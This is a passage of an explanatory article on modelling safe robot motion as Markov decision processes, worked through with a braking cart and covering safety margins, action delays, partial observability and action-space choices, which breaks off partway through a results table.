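# Markov Decision Processes for Safe Robot Motion: How States, Actions, Transitions, Rewards and Constraints Encode Task and Safety

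## What is a Markov decision process, and how does it describe a moving robot?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model for choosing actions one after another when their outcomes depend partly on chance. It specifies the states a system can be in, the actions its controller can take, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward, a number that scores each outcome. MDPs are named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied random processes whose next state depends only on the current one, and they extend such processes by adding a choice of action at each step.

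The Markov decision process grew out of operations research in the 1950s, which dealt with problems of stock, production and equipment replacement. Richard Bellman solved long chains of decisions by working backwards from the end. The method rests on a principle from 1953 that whatever the first decision was, the later ones must be the best possible for the state it led to. *Operational Research* (2023), a review of that field, still gives this principle as the method's foundation. Ronald Howard added a second solution method in 1960. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that he tried it on a toymaker's production, taxicabs in three city zones and the question of when to replace a car.

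Robot motion has the same structure. A robot acts many times a second, each command changes the situation in which the next is given, and friction, worn parts and passing people make the outcome uncertain. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) treats the MDP as the common basis of reinforcement learning, where a robot learns from a score, and imitation learning, where it learns from demonstrations. Writing a task as an MDP also lets engineers apply general-purpose learning algorithms to it.

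### A cart in front of an obstacle

Suppose a cart is rolling in a straight line towards a fixed obstacle d metres away, at a speed of v metres per second. The cart can brake or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and its controller picks a new command every 0.1 s. Its task is to stop close to the obstacle, perhaps to unload, without hitting it.

The *state* is everything about the present that bears on what happens next. The lecture notes *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* compare it to position and momentum in classical mechanics: someone who knows those, and the forces at work, can predict where an object will go without knowing where it has been. For the cart the state is the pair (d, v). The gap alone would not do, because a cart standing 1 m away and a cart arriving at 2 m/s from 1 m away have very different futures. This requirement has a name, the *Markov property*: given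 the current state and action, earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. (Real hardware often breaks it, for instance when commands take effect late.)

The *action* is the acceleration command a, which ranges from −2 to 2 m/s². For a robot arm, the action might be a list of motor torques.

The *transition model* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ when the controller takes action a in state s. For the cart, school physics supplies it:

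d′ = d − 0.1v − 0.005a

v′ = v + 0.1a

with the rule that the cart halts when its speed reaches zero and does not roll backwards. As written there is no chance in this at all; one next state has probability 1. A very similar example appears in a robotics course by Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*: a mobile robot approaches a docking station, and random noise disturbs both position and speed at every step. Lee's version also drops the small 0.005a term. That is a common simplification, and it is worth knowing what it does. Ten steps of full braking from 2 m/s cover 1.0 m in the equations above and 1.1 m without the term. Here the error is on the side of caution. While the cart accelerates, the same shortcut makes the gap look larger than it is.

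The *reward* r(s, a, s′) is the score for a single step. A simple choice for the cart is −0.2 for every step, to discourage delay, +10 for coming to rest with a gap of 0.25 m or less, and −10 for a collision, meaning that the gap reaches zero while the cart is still moving. Other rewards are equally valid mathematically but can encourage quite different behavior. Lee's docking reward subtracts weighted squares of the position error, the speed and the command, so a robot 10 cm short of the station gets the same score as one 10 cm past it, which is fine if the station is a painted line on the floor but not if it is a wall.

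Authors usually write these parts, along with a discount factor γ explained below, as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ), where S and A are the sets of all states and actions. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) describes its robot tasks this way, with continuous states and actions. Some theorists add a distribution over starting states and move γ into the objective, which changes only how the problem is written.

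### Return, value and the Bellman equation

A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Running a policy from some starting state produces a sequence of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the *return* adds them up:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives rewards less weight the later they arrive. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end, and it favours finishing sooner. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot that earns 100 points on reaching a goal and nothing before that. Without discounting, it would earn the same 100 points however long it took. The same notes also interpret γ as the probability that the robot survives each step, after which it either continues or earns nothing more. Under both interpretations, the effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps.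 Its length in seconds depends on how often the controller acts. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 10 seconds if the controller acts every 0.1 s, and 50 seconds if it acts every 0.5 s.

The *value function* of a policy, V^π(s), is the return to expect on average from state s when the controller follows policy π. The optimal value function V⋆(s) is the best that any policy can achieve from s, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

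V⋆(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV⋆(s′) ]

The term r(s, a, s′) is the reward for the current step. The term γV⋆(s′) is the best return available from the next state, discounted once because it starts one step later. The sum over s′, weighted by P, averages their total over the states that action a might lead to. For continuous states, the sum becomes an integral. The maximum then picks the action with the highest average. Since V⋆ appears on both sides, this is a system of equations, one for each state, that relates each state's value to the values of the states it can lead to.

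A *backup* evaluates the right-hand side for one state, using current estimates of the other values. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, repeatedly sweeps through all the states, backing up each one. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9 about 44 sweeps bring it below one per cent of its initial value. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the equation has exactly one solution when the sets of states and actions are finite. A controller that takes the maximising action in every state then does at least as well, from every starting state, as any other policy, including policies that use their whole history or choose actions at random. The robot therefore needs no memory to act optimally, provided that the state has the Markov property.

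### Two backups by hand

A coarser model of the cart keeps the arithmetic short. The controller acts every 0.5 s and has three commands: full braking, coasting and full acceleration. The cart's speed can only be 0, 1 or 2 m/s, and the gap is a whole number of quarter-metres. The speed and gap after each step are then also values the model allows, so they need no rounding.

| Speed now | Command | Distance covered | Speed after |
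|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | brake | 0.75 m | 1 m/s |
| 2 m/s | coast | 1.0 m | 2 m/s |
| 1 m/s | brake | 0.25 m | 0 |
| 1 m/s | coast | 0.5 m | 1 m/s |
| 1 m/s | accelerate | 0.75 m | 2 m/s |
| 0 | accelerate | 0.25 m | 1 m/s |

Suppose also that the floor is wet in patches, so that one brake command in ten does nothing and the cart coasts. Each half-second step now gives a reward of −1, the same rate per second as before. The +10 and −10 rewards stay the same, and γ is 0.9.

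At a gap of 0.25 m and a speed of 1 m/s, the cart can brake, coast or accelerate. If it brakes and the brakes grip, it stops just as it touches the obstacle, collects −1 + 10 = 9, and the trip ends. If the brakes slip, it hits the obstacle and collects −1 − 10 = −11. Braking therefore earns 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−11) = 7.0 on average. Coasting and accelerating both make a collision certain and earn −11. Braking is the best action, so V⋆(0.25, 1) = 7.0.

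The next state to solve has a gap of 1.0 m and a speed of 2 m/s. If the brakes grip, the cart moves to the state just solved, which has a value of 7.0, and the bracket comes to −1 + 0.9 × 7.0 = 5.3. If they slip, the cart covers the full metre and hits the obstacle, for −11. Braking is therefore worth 0.9 × 5.3 + 0.1 × (−11) = 3.67. Coasting is worth −11, and the cart is already at top speed, so V⋆(1.0, 2) = 3.67. This second backup needs to calculate only one step ahead because the 7.0 already includes the value of all later steps.

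Coasting is sometimes better than braking. At 0.75 m and 1 m/s, coasting leads to the first state and has a value of 5.3. Braking has a value of only about 3.9, because it usually leaves the cart half a metre short, and the cart then has to start moving again.

The value of 3.67 is an average, and no single trip has that return. From that state, 81 trips in 100 end at the unloading point, with a return of 7.1, and 19 end in a collision, with a return of about −11. Because the value function averages these outcomes into one number, nobody can recover the collision rate from it.

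### Failure, the safe set and the braking margin

An *episode* is one trip from a starting state to some end. *Termination* is the event that ends it, here either a successful stop or a collision. The return formula assumes that rewards go on forever, so on termination the process enters an *absorbing* state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward from then on. The infinite sum is then correct for a trip of any length. An *absorbing failure state* is one that the process enters on collision and never leaves. The real cart might well survive a bump and drive on, but the designer makes the state absorbing so that nothing after the bump can make up for it.

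An absorbing state can also have a nonzero reward. In one of Grand-Clément's worked examples, an absorbing state gives a reward of −1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of −1/(1 − γ). This total is −10 when γ is 0.9 and −100 when γ is 0.99. A designer who uses this convention and later adjusts the discount factor also changes the penalty for a crash, perhaps without noticing.

An episode can also end at a fixed time, and then the best action may depend on the time left. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a losing hockey team that takes its goalkeeper off the ice in the last seconds, which would be foolish at the start of the game. With a deadline, the policy and the value function must depend on the time remaining as well as the state.

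The *safe set* contains the states that the robot is allowed to be in. The obvious candidate for the cart is every state with a positive gap, and it is wrong. At 0.5 m and 2 m/s the cart has hit nothing yet, but full braking will only slow it to 1.4 m/s by the time it arrives. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, work through this case for a point that moves along a line with limited acceleration. The gap by itself fails as a measure of safety for two reasons. Its rate of change depends on the speed and not on the current command, so a check on that rate cannot tell a good command from a bad one. And the set of states with gap zero or more includes states that no permitted command can keep inside it. Their remedy is to subtract the stopping distance, which is the speed squared over twice the maximum braking. For the cart that gives

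h(d, v) = d − v²/4

The function h is the cart's *safety margin*. It is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. When h is zero or more, full braking always stops the cart in time. The cart needs 1.0 m to stop from 2 m/s and 0.25 m from 1 m/s, so halving the speed cuts the stopping distance to a quarter.

The margin h also shows how much stopping room each command uses. In the original cart, which acts every 0.1 s, a step of full braking leaves h unchanged because the gap shrinks by as much as the stopping distance. At 2 m/s, a step of coasting reduces h by 0.2 m, and a step of full acceleration reduces it by 0.42 m. A cart moving at 2 m/s with h = 0.3 m can therefore safely coast for one more step, but not accelerate fully.

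The same expression appears across the collision-avoidance literature. *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions* (2024) also subtracts a fixed buffer and uses the speed at which the two bodies approach each other, so the formula covers moving obstacles too. The braking value used in the formula needs more scrutiny than the formula itself. *SCET-CBF* (2026), a navigation method for a car-like robot, has a braking limit of 5 m/s² but uses 0.055 m/s² in the margin, as a conservative lower bound on how quickly braking and steering together can reduce the closing speed. At 1 m/s, the formula gives a required distance of 0.1 m with the first value and about 9 m with the second.

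A safe set is reliable only if the transition model used to compute it is accurate. Both states in the backups above have h = 0, so a cart with reliable brakes would never crash from either. If the brakes fail one time in ten, a cart starting from the faster state crashes on 19 trips in 100.

### Learning the policy, and where safety enters

Value iteration needs an explicit transition model and a table with a row for every state. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven velocities, and dividing each into only ten levels would give 10¹⁴ rows. *Reinforcement learning* solves the MDP approximately, from experience. The learner runs its current policy, on the robot or more often in a simulator, and records its actions, the rewards it received and the states that followed. It uses those records to correct its estimates of value, shifts the policy towards actions that turned out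 better than expected, and repeats this many times. It needs only samples from P, not a formula for it. The policy is usually a neural network, and Lee notes that this moves computation from the moment of control to training, because the trained network produces a command in one evaluation, without searching through possible futures. However, the learner finds out about collisions largely by having them, which is one reason so much of the training happens in simulation.

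A designer can put a safety concern into any part of the model, and the choice of part changes what the designer has asked for. Suppose the cart should not hit the obstacle. If this is written into the reward, as the −10 above, other rewards can outweigh the penalty. A cart at rest half a metre from the obstacle could stay there forever and never crash, but it would receive −1 per step, or −10 in all, while setting off has a value of 5.3. The optimal policy therefore sets off, with a one-in-ten chance of a collision. Whether a larger penalty would prevent this depends on its size. If the requirement is instead written into the actions, as a ban on any command that would take h below zero, the policy cannot choose such a command, however large the reward.

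A designer can also make the transition model pessimistic by assuming that the brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², so that stopping from 2 m/s takes 1.33 m. This assumption concerns the floor and leaves the penalty for a crash unchanged. Adding a state variable, such as how wet the floor is, doesn't change the penalty either, but it lets the policy slow down where that matters. The discount factor reduces the weight of later collisions. With γ = 0.99 and a step every 0.1 s, a collision ten seconds away counts a little over a third as much as one now. A constrained MDP removes collisions from the reward, records them as a separate cost and limits that cost. A designer who would tolerate one collision in a thousand trips can then set that limit directly instead of searching for a penalty that produces it.

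## What must the state contain for the Markov property to hold?

A robot can act optimally without memory only if its state has the Markov property. Formally, for every state, action and history,

P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀) = P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The left side predicts the next state and reward from everything that has happened so far, while the right side uses only the present. The property holds when the two predictions always agree.

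If the cart's state contains only its gap to the obstacle, the Markov property fails because past readings would improve the prediction. Under full braking from 1 m away, a cart travelling at 1 m/s stops in time and one travelling at 3 m/s hits the obstacle at about 2.2 m/s, but a prediction based only on the current gap and action is the same for both. If both carts had been coasting, a gap reading from a tenth of a second earlier would distinguish them, because the slow one was then 1.1 m away and the fast one 1.3 m away. When the state also includes speed, the older reading adds nothing to the prediction.

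The cart is the same under both descriptions, so whether the Markov property holds depends on which variables the engineer chose to put in the state. Mysore (2026) makes the same distinction in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, where the underlying physics remains Markov and the violation is in the stream of sensor readings. In principle, an engineer can always restore the property by making the entire history the state, but then no state occurs twice and the learner can hardly reuse its experience. The state should instead be a short list of variables that makes the rest of the history redundant.

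A learner that uses only the gap as its state estimates the result of braking at 1 m by averaging over the speeds at which the cart arrived there, and those speeds depend on the policy it was following. Once the policy improves and the cart arrives more slowly, the apparent transition model changes and the values learned earlier are wrong.

The Markov property allows uncertain outcomes. In the earlier worked example, one brake command in ten did nothing, which is fine as long as each slip is independent of the last. But the floor in that example was wet in patches, and a cart that has just slipped is probably still on a wet patch. Suppose a cart at 0.75 m and 1 m/s keeps braking. One slip brings it to 0.25 m, still at 1 m/s, and a second slip causes a collision. If slips are independent, this happens 1 time in 100. If the patches are so long that a first slip guarantees a second, it happens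 1 time in 10, even though any single brake command is no more likely to fail than before. The previous slip then helps predict the next one in a way that (d, v) can't, so the state needs a variable for the floor.

### Commands that take effect late

Suppose the cart is moving at 2 m/s with a gap of 1.2 m to the obstacle when the controller commands full braking. If the command takes effect at once, the cart stops 0.2 m short of the obstacle. If it takes effect 0.2 s late and the cart coasts in the meantime, the cart travels 0.4 m before braking. It then has 0.8 m left but needs 1.0 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s.

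Whether the cart coasts before the new command takes effect depends on commands the controller has already sent. At 0.1 s per step, two of these have not yet taken effect. If both are brake commands, the cart stops in time, but if both are full acceleration, it hits the obstacle at about 1.6 m/s. The gap, speed and new command are the same whether the cart coasts, brakes or accelerates in the meantime, so (d, v) no longer has the Markov property.

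Adding the queue of pending commands to the state, a form of state augmentation, restores the Markov property. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, prove that an MDP with an n-step action delay is equivalent to an undelayed MDP on the state space S × Aⁿ, which combines the original state with the last n commands. The proof fixes a policy and shows that it produces the same starting distribution, transition probabilities and rewards in both processes. Every policy therefore has the same return in both, so the same policy is best for both.

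For the cart with a two-step delay the enlarged state is (d, v, b₁, b₂), where b₁ is the command about to act and b₂ the one behind it. When the controller issues a new command a, the state changes as follows:

d′ = d − 0.1v − 0.005b₁

v′ = v + 0.1b₁

b₁′ = b₂

b₂′ = a

The new command appears only in the last line, so it cannot affect the cart for two steps. A safety check therefore has to evaluate the margin h at the point where the new command will start to act. With two coasting commands pending, the margin becomes d − 0.2v − v²/4, which is −0.2 m for the cart above, whereas the formula without the delay gives +0.2 m.

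Delay arises because sensors take time to report, the computer takes time to choose an action, and the actuator takes time to respond. Chen and colleagues mention that a hydraulic car brake usually needs more than 0.4 s to reach the requested deceleration. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, point out that only the total delay matters for the decision. Late observations and late actions therefore lead to the same kind of state. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) combines the last state the robot observed with every command it has issued since. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) found in simulation that performance fell by similar amounts as observation delay or action delay grew.

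Augmenting the state for an n-step delay gives a table with |S| · |A|ⁿ rows. With the three commands of the coarse cart model, a two-step delay multiplies the table by 9, a four-step delay by 81 and a twenty-step delay by about 3.5 billion. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, prove that policy iteration, Howard's method from 1960, needs a number of rounds at least proportional to |S| · |A|ⁿ in the worst case. A neural network needs no table, and its input grows only linearly with the delay. Even so, the network for a simulated humanoid with 17 motors and a delay of 20 steps needs 340 inputs beyond the original 376, and the learner has to find out from experience what they mean.

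Much of that learning is unnecessary, because the designer already knows how the queue behaves. Chen and colleagues built an algorithm that learns only the undelayed model P(s′ | s, a). It runs this model forward through the pending commands to predict where the robot will be when the next command takes effect, and plans from there. They compared it with a model-free learner that takes the whole enlarged state as input. One of the tasks was a simulated pendulum that a motor has to swing upright, and the mean rewards were as follows:

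| Delay in steps | Planner with learned model | Model-free learner on S × Aⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 121 |
| 2 | 164 | 109 |
| 4 | 160 | 80 |
| 8 | 163 | −110 |
| 16 | 153 | −123 |

In every row, the planner used the same model, learned from 2,000 transitions at a one-step delay, while the model-free learner had to start again each time the delay changed. The comparison somewhat favors the planner, which also received the reward function and the exact length of the delay. But it shows that an augmented state can be sufficient in theory and still hard to learn from.

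Derman and colleagues leave the queue out of the policy's input. They prove that a policy that depends only on the original state can be optimal under delay, provided that its rule may change over time. Their algorithm predicts the state n steps ahead and chooses an action as if that state were the present one. It beat both a standard learner and an augmented one in 39 of 42 experiments, with delays of up to 25 steps. Its weakness is that it predicts only one possible future, and small prediction errors compound. Lee and colleagues tested a continuous-control variant with random delays of up to five steps. It scored 964 on an inverted pendulum, the same as a learner without delay, but 419 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 3,228 without delay.

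None of these methods recovers the time lost to the delay. Derman and colleagues show this with a two-state system that flips to the other state with probability p at each step, whatever the controller does. The controller earns a point when its action matches the current state. Under an m-step delay, the best fixed rule earns a fraction (1 + (2p − 1)ᵐ)/2 of the undelayed return. With p = 0.9, that is 90 per cent at one step and 66 per cent at five. Adding the pending commands to the state would not help here, because they do not affect the system's transitions. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, proves more generally that longer delays lower the best attainable return.

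### When the delay itself varies

Radio links and busy computers delay some messages more than others. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020) recorded the delays between a computer and a flying robot over WiFi and defined a matching MDP. Its state space is S × A^K × ℕ², where K is the longest possible total delay and the two whole numbers record the current observation and action delays, so the controller's choice of action can depend on how old its information is. In their simulations, a standard algorithm that used only the latest observation did little better than random.

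Lee and colleagues propose a simpler method, in which the controller holds every observation until it has reached the maximum delay. This makes the random delay constant, so the S × Aⁿ construction applies. On a simulated running robot that acts every 0.05 s, a learner without delay scored about 8,600, and one that ignored the delay scored −280, the same as random actions. A learner that held observations this way scored about 5,600 with delays of up to 5 steps, 4,800 with up to 10 and 3,700 with up to 20.

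A controller that waits performs as well as it would under a constant delay of the maximum length, but it can perform much worse than one that uses fresh data. If the cart's radio link usually takes 0.1 s and occasionally 0.5 s, the waiting controller always acts on information that is 0.5 s old, and at 2 m/s the cart covers a metre in that time. The method also requires a maximum delay, which does not exist if messages can be lost.

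Delays can disrupt learning and control on real robots, but training can account for them. *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) found that learning on a UR5 industrial arm was highly sensitive to delays. *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025) describes a humanoid that jittered until its designers added a one-step delay to half of its training simulations. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026), a policy trained in simulation adds small torque corrections to a conventional controller. Under random delays of 90 to 290 ms, its average tracking error was 3.7 cm in simulation and 4.5 cm on a real arm without retraining.

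In *Learning to Act While Waiting*, Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot whose large pretrained network needs about 0.17 s to compute its next batch of movements, while the robot carries on with the previous batch. A small second network learns to steer the large one. The tasks were to plug in a power connector, put a shoe in a narrow bag and set a bag upright in position. When the small network received only the observation from the start of the computation, it had difficulty reaching 80 per cent success on two of the three tasks. When it also received the pending actions and a newer observation, taken partway through the computation, success started at about 40 per cent and rose to nearly 100 per cent on all three tasks within 100 to 125 attempts.

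They also tried the pending actions alone, which worked about as well on two tasks but failed on the bag placement. This may be because pending actions account for what the robot is about to do, but only a new observation can show what everything else has done in the meantime. The size of the difference is a little surprising, since the observation was only 0.05 s newer. The success rates are averages over the last ten attempts, so "nearly 100 per cent" is a rough estimate. A policy that fails one time in four would still succeed ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

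### Quantities that the sensors leave out

Velocity is commonly left out of the state because cameras and distance sensors measure position. Mysore tested the effect on a simulated cart that must balance a pole. The learner scored 500, the maximum, when it observed all four variables, but only 43 when the two velocities in the observation were set to zero. In an earlier study, *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Mysore removed one variable at a time from the same task. Performance collapsed without the pole's angle or angular velocity, while removing the cart's position had little effect.

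Contact is hard to detect with a camera alone. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an arm push a 7 cm wooden block to a target. The camera's estimate of the block's position was sometimes off by more than 2 cm, and the controller could not distinguish such an error from real movement. The arm sometimes moved back and forth near the block without ever pushing it. Touch sensors on the fingertips let the controller tell the two apart, because a block that nothing is touching should not be moving.

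Payload and friction usually stay constant during a trip but differ between trips. A cart with twice the mass and the same braking force slows at 1 m/s² instead of 2, so it needs 2.0 m to stop from 2 m/s instead of 1.0 m. Both carts have the same gap and speed when braking starts, so the load could be inferred only from how each cart responded to earlier commands. Joint friction can matter as much. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that a two-legged robot collapsed immediately on real hardware if its training simulation had not modelled joint friction accurately.

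Temperature and wear change more slowly. A motor's resistance rises as it heats up, so the same voltage produces less torque, and brake pads wear down over months. These changes also break stationarity, the assumption that the same state and action lead to the same distribution of outcomes at any time. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) distinguishes this from the Markov assumption. By afternoon, a policy that stopped the cart reliably in the morning may stop it too late. Adding a temperature reading to the state restores both assumptions, at least for heat.

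Other people and vehicles are harder to capture in the state. Suppose someone pushes a trolley behind a shelf beside the cart's track. The current camera image is identical to that of an empty aisle, but the image from a second ago shows the person. The earlier image therefore helps predict what happens next, so the current image alone doesn't satisfy the Markov property. Adding the earlier image to the state lets the controller infer that someone is behind the shelf, but not whether they are about to step onto the track or wait for the cart to pass. At best, the controller can use their posture and walking speed to estimate the probability of each.

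### Acting on a belief

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is the model for such cases. It keeps the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an MDP and adds a set of observations, together with the probability O(o | s′) of each observation o in each state s′. The robot receives o but not s′. What it can compute is a *belief state* b, the probability of each possible state given everything it has observed and done. After an action a and a new observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

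b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over s predicts the system's new state. The factor O(o | s′) gives more weight to states that would have made the observation likely, and ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the observation, so beliefs have the Markov property even when observations do not. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. A robot with delays is a special case, in which the belief comes from running the last known state forward through the pending commands.

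Shi explains the consequences with a standard puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the other gives 10, and listening gives −1 and the right answer 85 per cent of the time. Someone who has heard the tiger once on the left should believe with probability 0.85 that it is there. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so listening again is better. A second sound from the left raises the belief to 0.97 and the expected reward of opening the right-hand door to about 6.7. If the second sound comes from the right, the belief returns to 0.5.

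This also shows why a fixed window of past observations can fail. The belief depends on how many more times the sound has come from the left than from the right since the start. The oldest sound counts as much as the newest, so a controller that keeps only the last five observations loses information when it hears a sixth.

An optimal policy for a POMDP will sometimes take an action purely to learn something, as listening does here. A cart on an unfamiliar floor can do the same by touching its brakes while the gap is still large. In an ordinary MDP, the controller has no reason to do this because it already knows the state. The drawback of a POMDP is that exact solutions quickly become impractical as the number of hidden states grows. The belief is a single number for two hidden states, but 999 independent numbers for a thousand.

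### Memory, estimators and extra sensors

In practice, most engineers approximate the belief. The simplest way is to stack the last few observations and give them to the policy. With only three observations in the stack, the score of Mysore's pole balancer recovered from 43 to 500. Stacking works because the policy can estimate the missing velocity from the difference between recent positions.

Sensor noise limits the accuracy of speed estimates from stacked readings. If the cart's gap sensor can be 1 cm off in either direction, two readings 0.1 s apart can misstate the speed by 0.2 m/s. A cart moving at 2 m/s may then appear to be moving at 1.8 m/s, which makes its computed stopping distance 19 cm too short. Readings 0.4 s apart reduce the error from noise to 0.05 m/s, but they give the average speed over that interval, which is 0.4 m/s below the current speed when the cart is under full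 acceleration. A short stack also contains no information about the payload if the cart last braked ten seconds ago.

A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from step to step and updates them with each observation, so it has no fixed window and can in principle retain information about a slip or a heavy load for as long as necessary. What it retains depends on training. If information about an event seldom improved the return during training, then training is unlikely to teach the network to retain it. This applies to rare hazards, because they seldom occur. Engineers also can't easily check what the numbers represent.

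State estimators such as the Kalman filter keep an explicit summary of past readings. The filter predicts the cart's next gap and speed from the transition model, compares the prediction with the sensor reading, and corrects it by an amount that depends on the assumed uncertainty of each. This handles noisy speeds much better than a raw difference does. But errors in the model cause errors in the estimate, so a filter that assumes 2 m/s² of braking will at first mispredict the motion of an overloaded cart. Information is also lost when the filter passes only its best estimate to the policy. If a hidden person is equally likely to be on the left or on the right, the average position is in the middle, where there is nobody. A policy that receives only this average may treat both sides as clear.

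An additional sensor can supply information that memory cannot. With force and touch readings, Lin and colleagues' arm succeeded more often, both in simulation and in ten real trials per method. However, they also changed the reward and added a corrective reflex, so their results do not isolate the sensors' contribution. The sensors were difficult to calibrate, so the researchers reduced each reading to a yes or no, with a threshold of 50 N for dangerous force. The policy therefore cannot distinguish a push of 5 N from one of 45 N. A force sensor also cannot detect a collision until contact has begun.

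### Testing whether the state is good enough

The definition suggests testing whether older observations improve the prediction of the next one. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) introduced a formal version of this test, which Shi's survey explains. One learned model predicts forwards from the current observation and action, and a second predicts backwards from the next. The test combines them so that errors in either affect the result less. The analyst applies it first to single observations, then to pairs and longer windows, until it stops rejecting the Markov property. If it rejects at every length, the data probably come from a POMDP. On the tiger puzzle, with at least 100 recorded sequences, the test rejected the property almost every time for windows of up to seven observations. When the researchers added the tiger's true position to the observation, rejections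 fell to about the false alarm rate.

Shi also applies two such tests to hourly glucose readings from six people with diabetes, where the task is to choose insulin doses. Both tests reject windows of one to three hours but not four. A policy based on four hours of readings had an estimated return of −52.6, against −90.8 for one hour. But an eight-hour window reached −54.9, so the data clearly show that one hour is too little but are much weaker evidence that four is best. A test may also fail to reject a window because it has too little data.

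Mysore's violation score is a simpler measure aimed specifically at reinforcement learning. A flexible statistical model first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. A linear model then predicts the remaining error, once with older observations and once without, and the score is the fraction of error that the older observations remove. Mysore tested the score by adding noise that drifts over time to the sensors in six simulated tasks, giving 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm. The score rose with the drift in 7 of them. It fell in 8 because the flexible model had already learned the noise pattern, leaving no pattern for the linear model to capture, so a low score is weak evidence that a state is adequate.

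When the noise was present throughout training, reward fell significantly in 13 of the 16 combinations. One simulated runner's reward dropped from 8,920 to −42. Part of this harm may be due to the size of the noise, since the most strongly drifting noise also had about five times the variance of independent noise from the same source. In Mysore's 2025 experiments, large independent noise cut rewards while hardly raising an earlier version of the score, so poor performance alone does not show that the state is missing something.

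The result also depends on how the robot was moving when it collected the data. For the pole balancer without velocities, the score was 0.42 under a trained policy and 0.002 under random actions, with the same sensors. Engineers who test a state with random motions before training could easily conclude that nothing is missing. Any score based on average error is also insensitive to rare gaps. If a shelf hides a person on one trip in a thousand, the other 999 trips dominate the average and the score stays close to zero.

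## What should count as an action, and can unsafe actions be removed in advance?

So far the cart's action has been an acceleration, which the cart carries out exactly. A real robot usually has a lower-level controller between the policy and the motors, and the designer chooses how much to leave to it. This choice changes the MDP. The policy learns from the states that follow its commands, so whatever the lower-level controller does in between becomes part of the transition model.

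### From torques to waypoints

The most direct action is a torque for each joint. Torques give the policy full control over movement and contact force, but the policy has to learn to hold the arm up against gravity and allow for the inertia of every link, as well as learning the task.

Most designers put a joint controller underneath instead. Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, use one that behaves like a spring and a damper on each joint:

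τ = K(q* − q) + D(q̇* − q̇)

Here τ is the torque, q and q̇ are the measured joint positions and velocities, q* and q̇* are the desired ones, and K and D set the stiffness and damping. If the action is a joint position, the policy supplies q* and the controller computes q̇* from successive targets. If the action is a joint velocity, the policy supplies q̇* and the controller adds it up over time to get q*. The policy can also command the position or velocity of the hand, in which case another layer converts hand movements into joint movements, a calculation called inverse kinematics.

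Suppose the cart's policy commands a speed instead of an acceleration. The lower controller can reduce the speed by only 0.2 m/s in a 0.1 s step, so at 2 m/s, commands of 1.8, 1 and 0 m/s all slow the cart to 1.8 m/s by the end of the step. Holding a steady speed becomes trivial to learn, but the cart can't brake any harder than before.

The action can also be a change in the target, added to either the joint's measured position or the previous target. If it is added to the previous target, that target belongs in the state, because two arms in the same position with different targets will move differently after the same command.

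A waypoint is the robot's next destination, and it leaves the most decisions to the layer below. The cart's policy might command a stop 0.2 m from the obstacle, and a separate planner would choose every acceleration on the way. If the trip takes k steps, the value of the state on arrival must be discounted by γᵏ instead of γ. The policy has far fewer decisions to learn, but it can't react until the cart arrives, unless the planner allows interruptions. It also depends on the planner for safety along the route, since a straight line between two safe places can pass through a wall.

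### Results on real arms

Aljalbout and colleagues compared 13 kinds of action on two tasks: moving an arm's hand to a target, and pushing a wooden box to a target on a table. For each kind of action and each task they trained five policies in simulation and ran the best three on a real seven-joint Franka arm. The policy acted 60 times a second and the joint controller 1,000 times, so each action lasted for about 17 controller updates. These are the success rates, in per cent, for the five basic kinds of action:

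| Action | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 100 | 64 | 40 | not run |
| Joint position | 100 | 6 | 87 | 4 |
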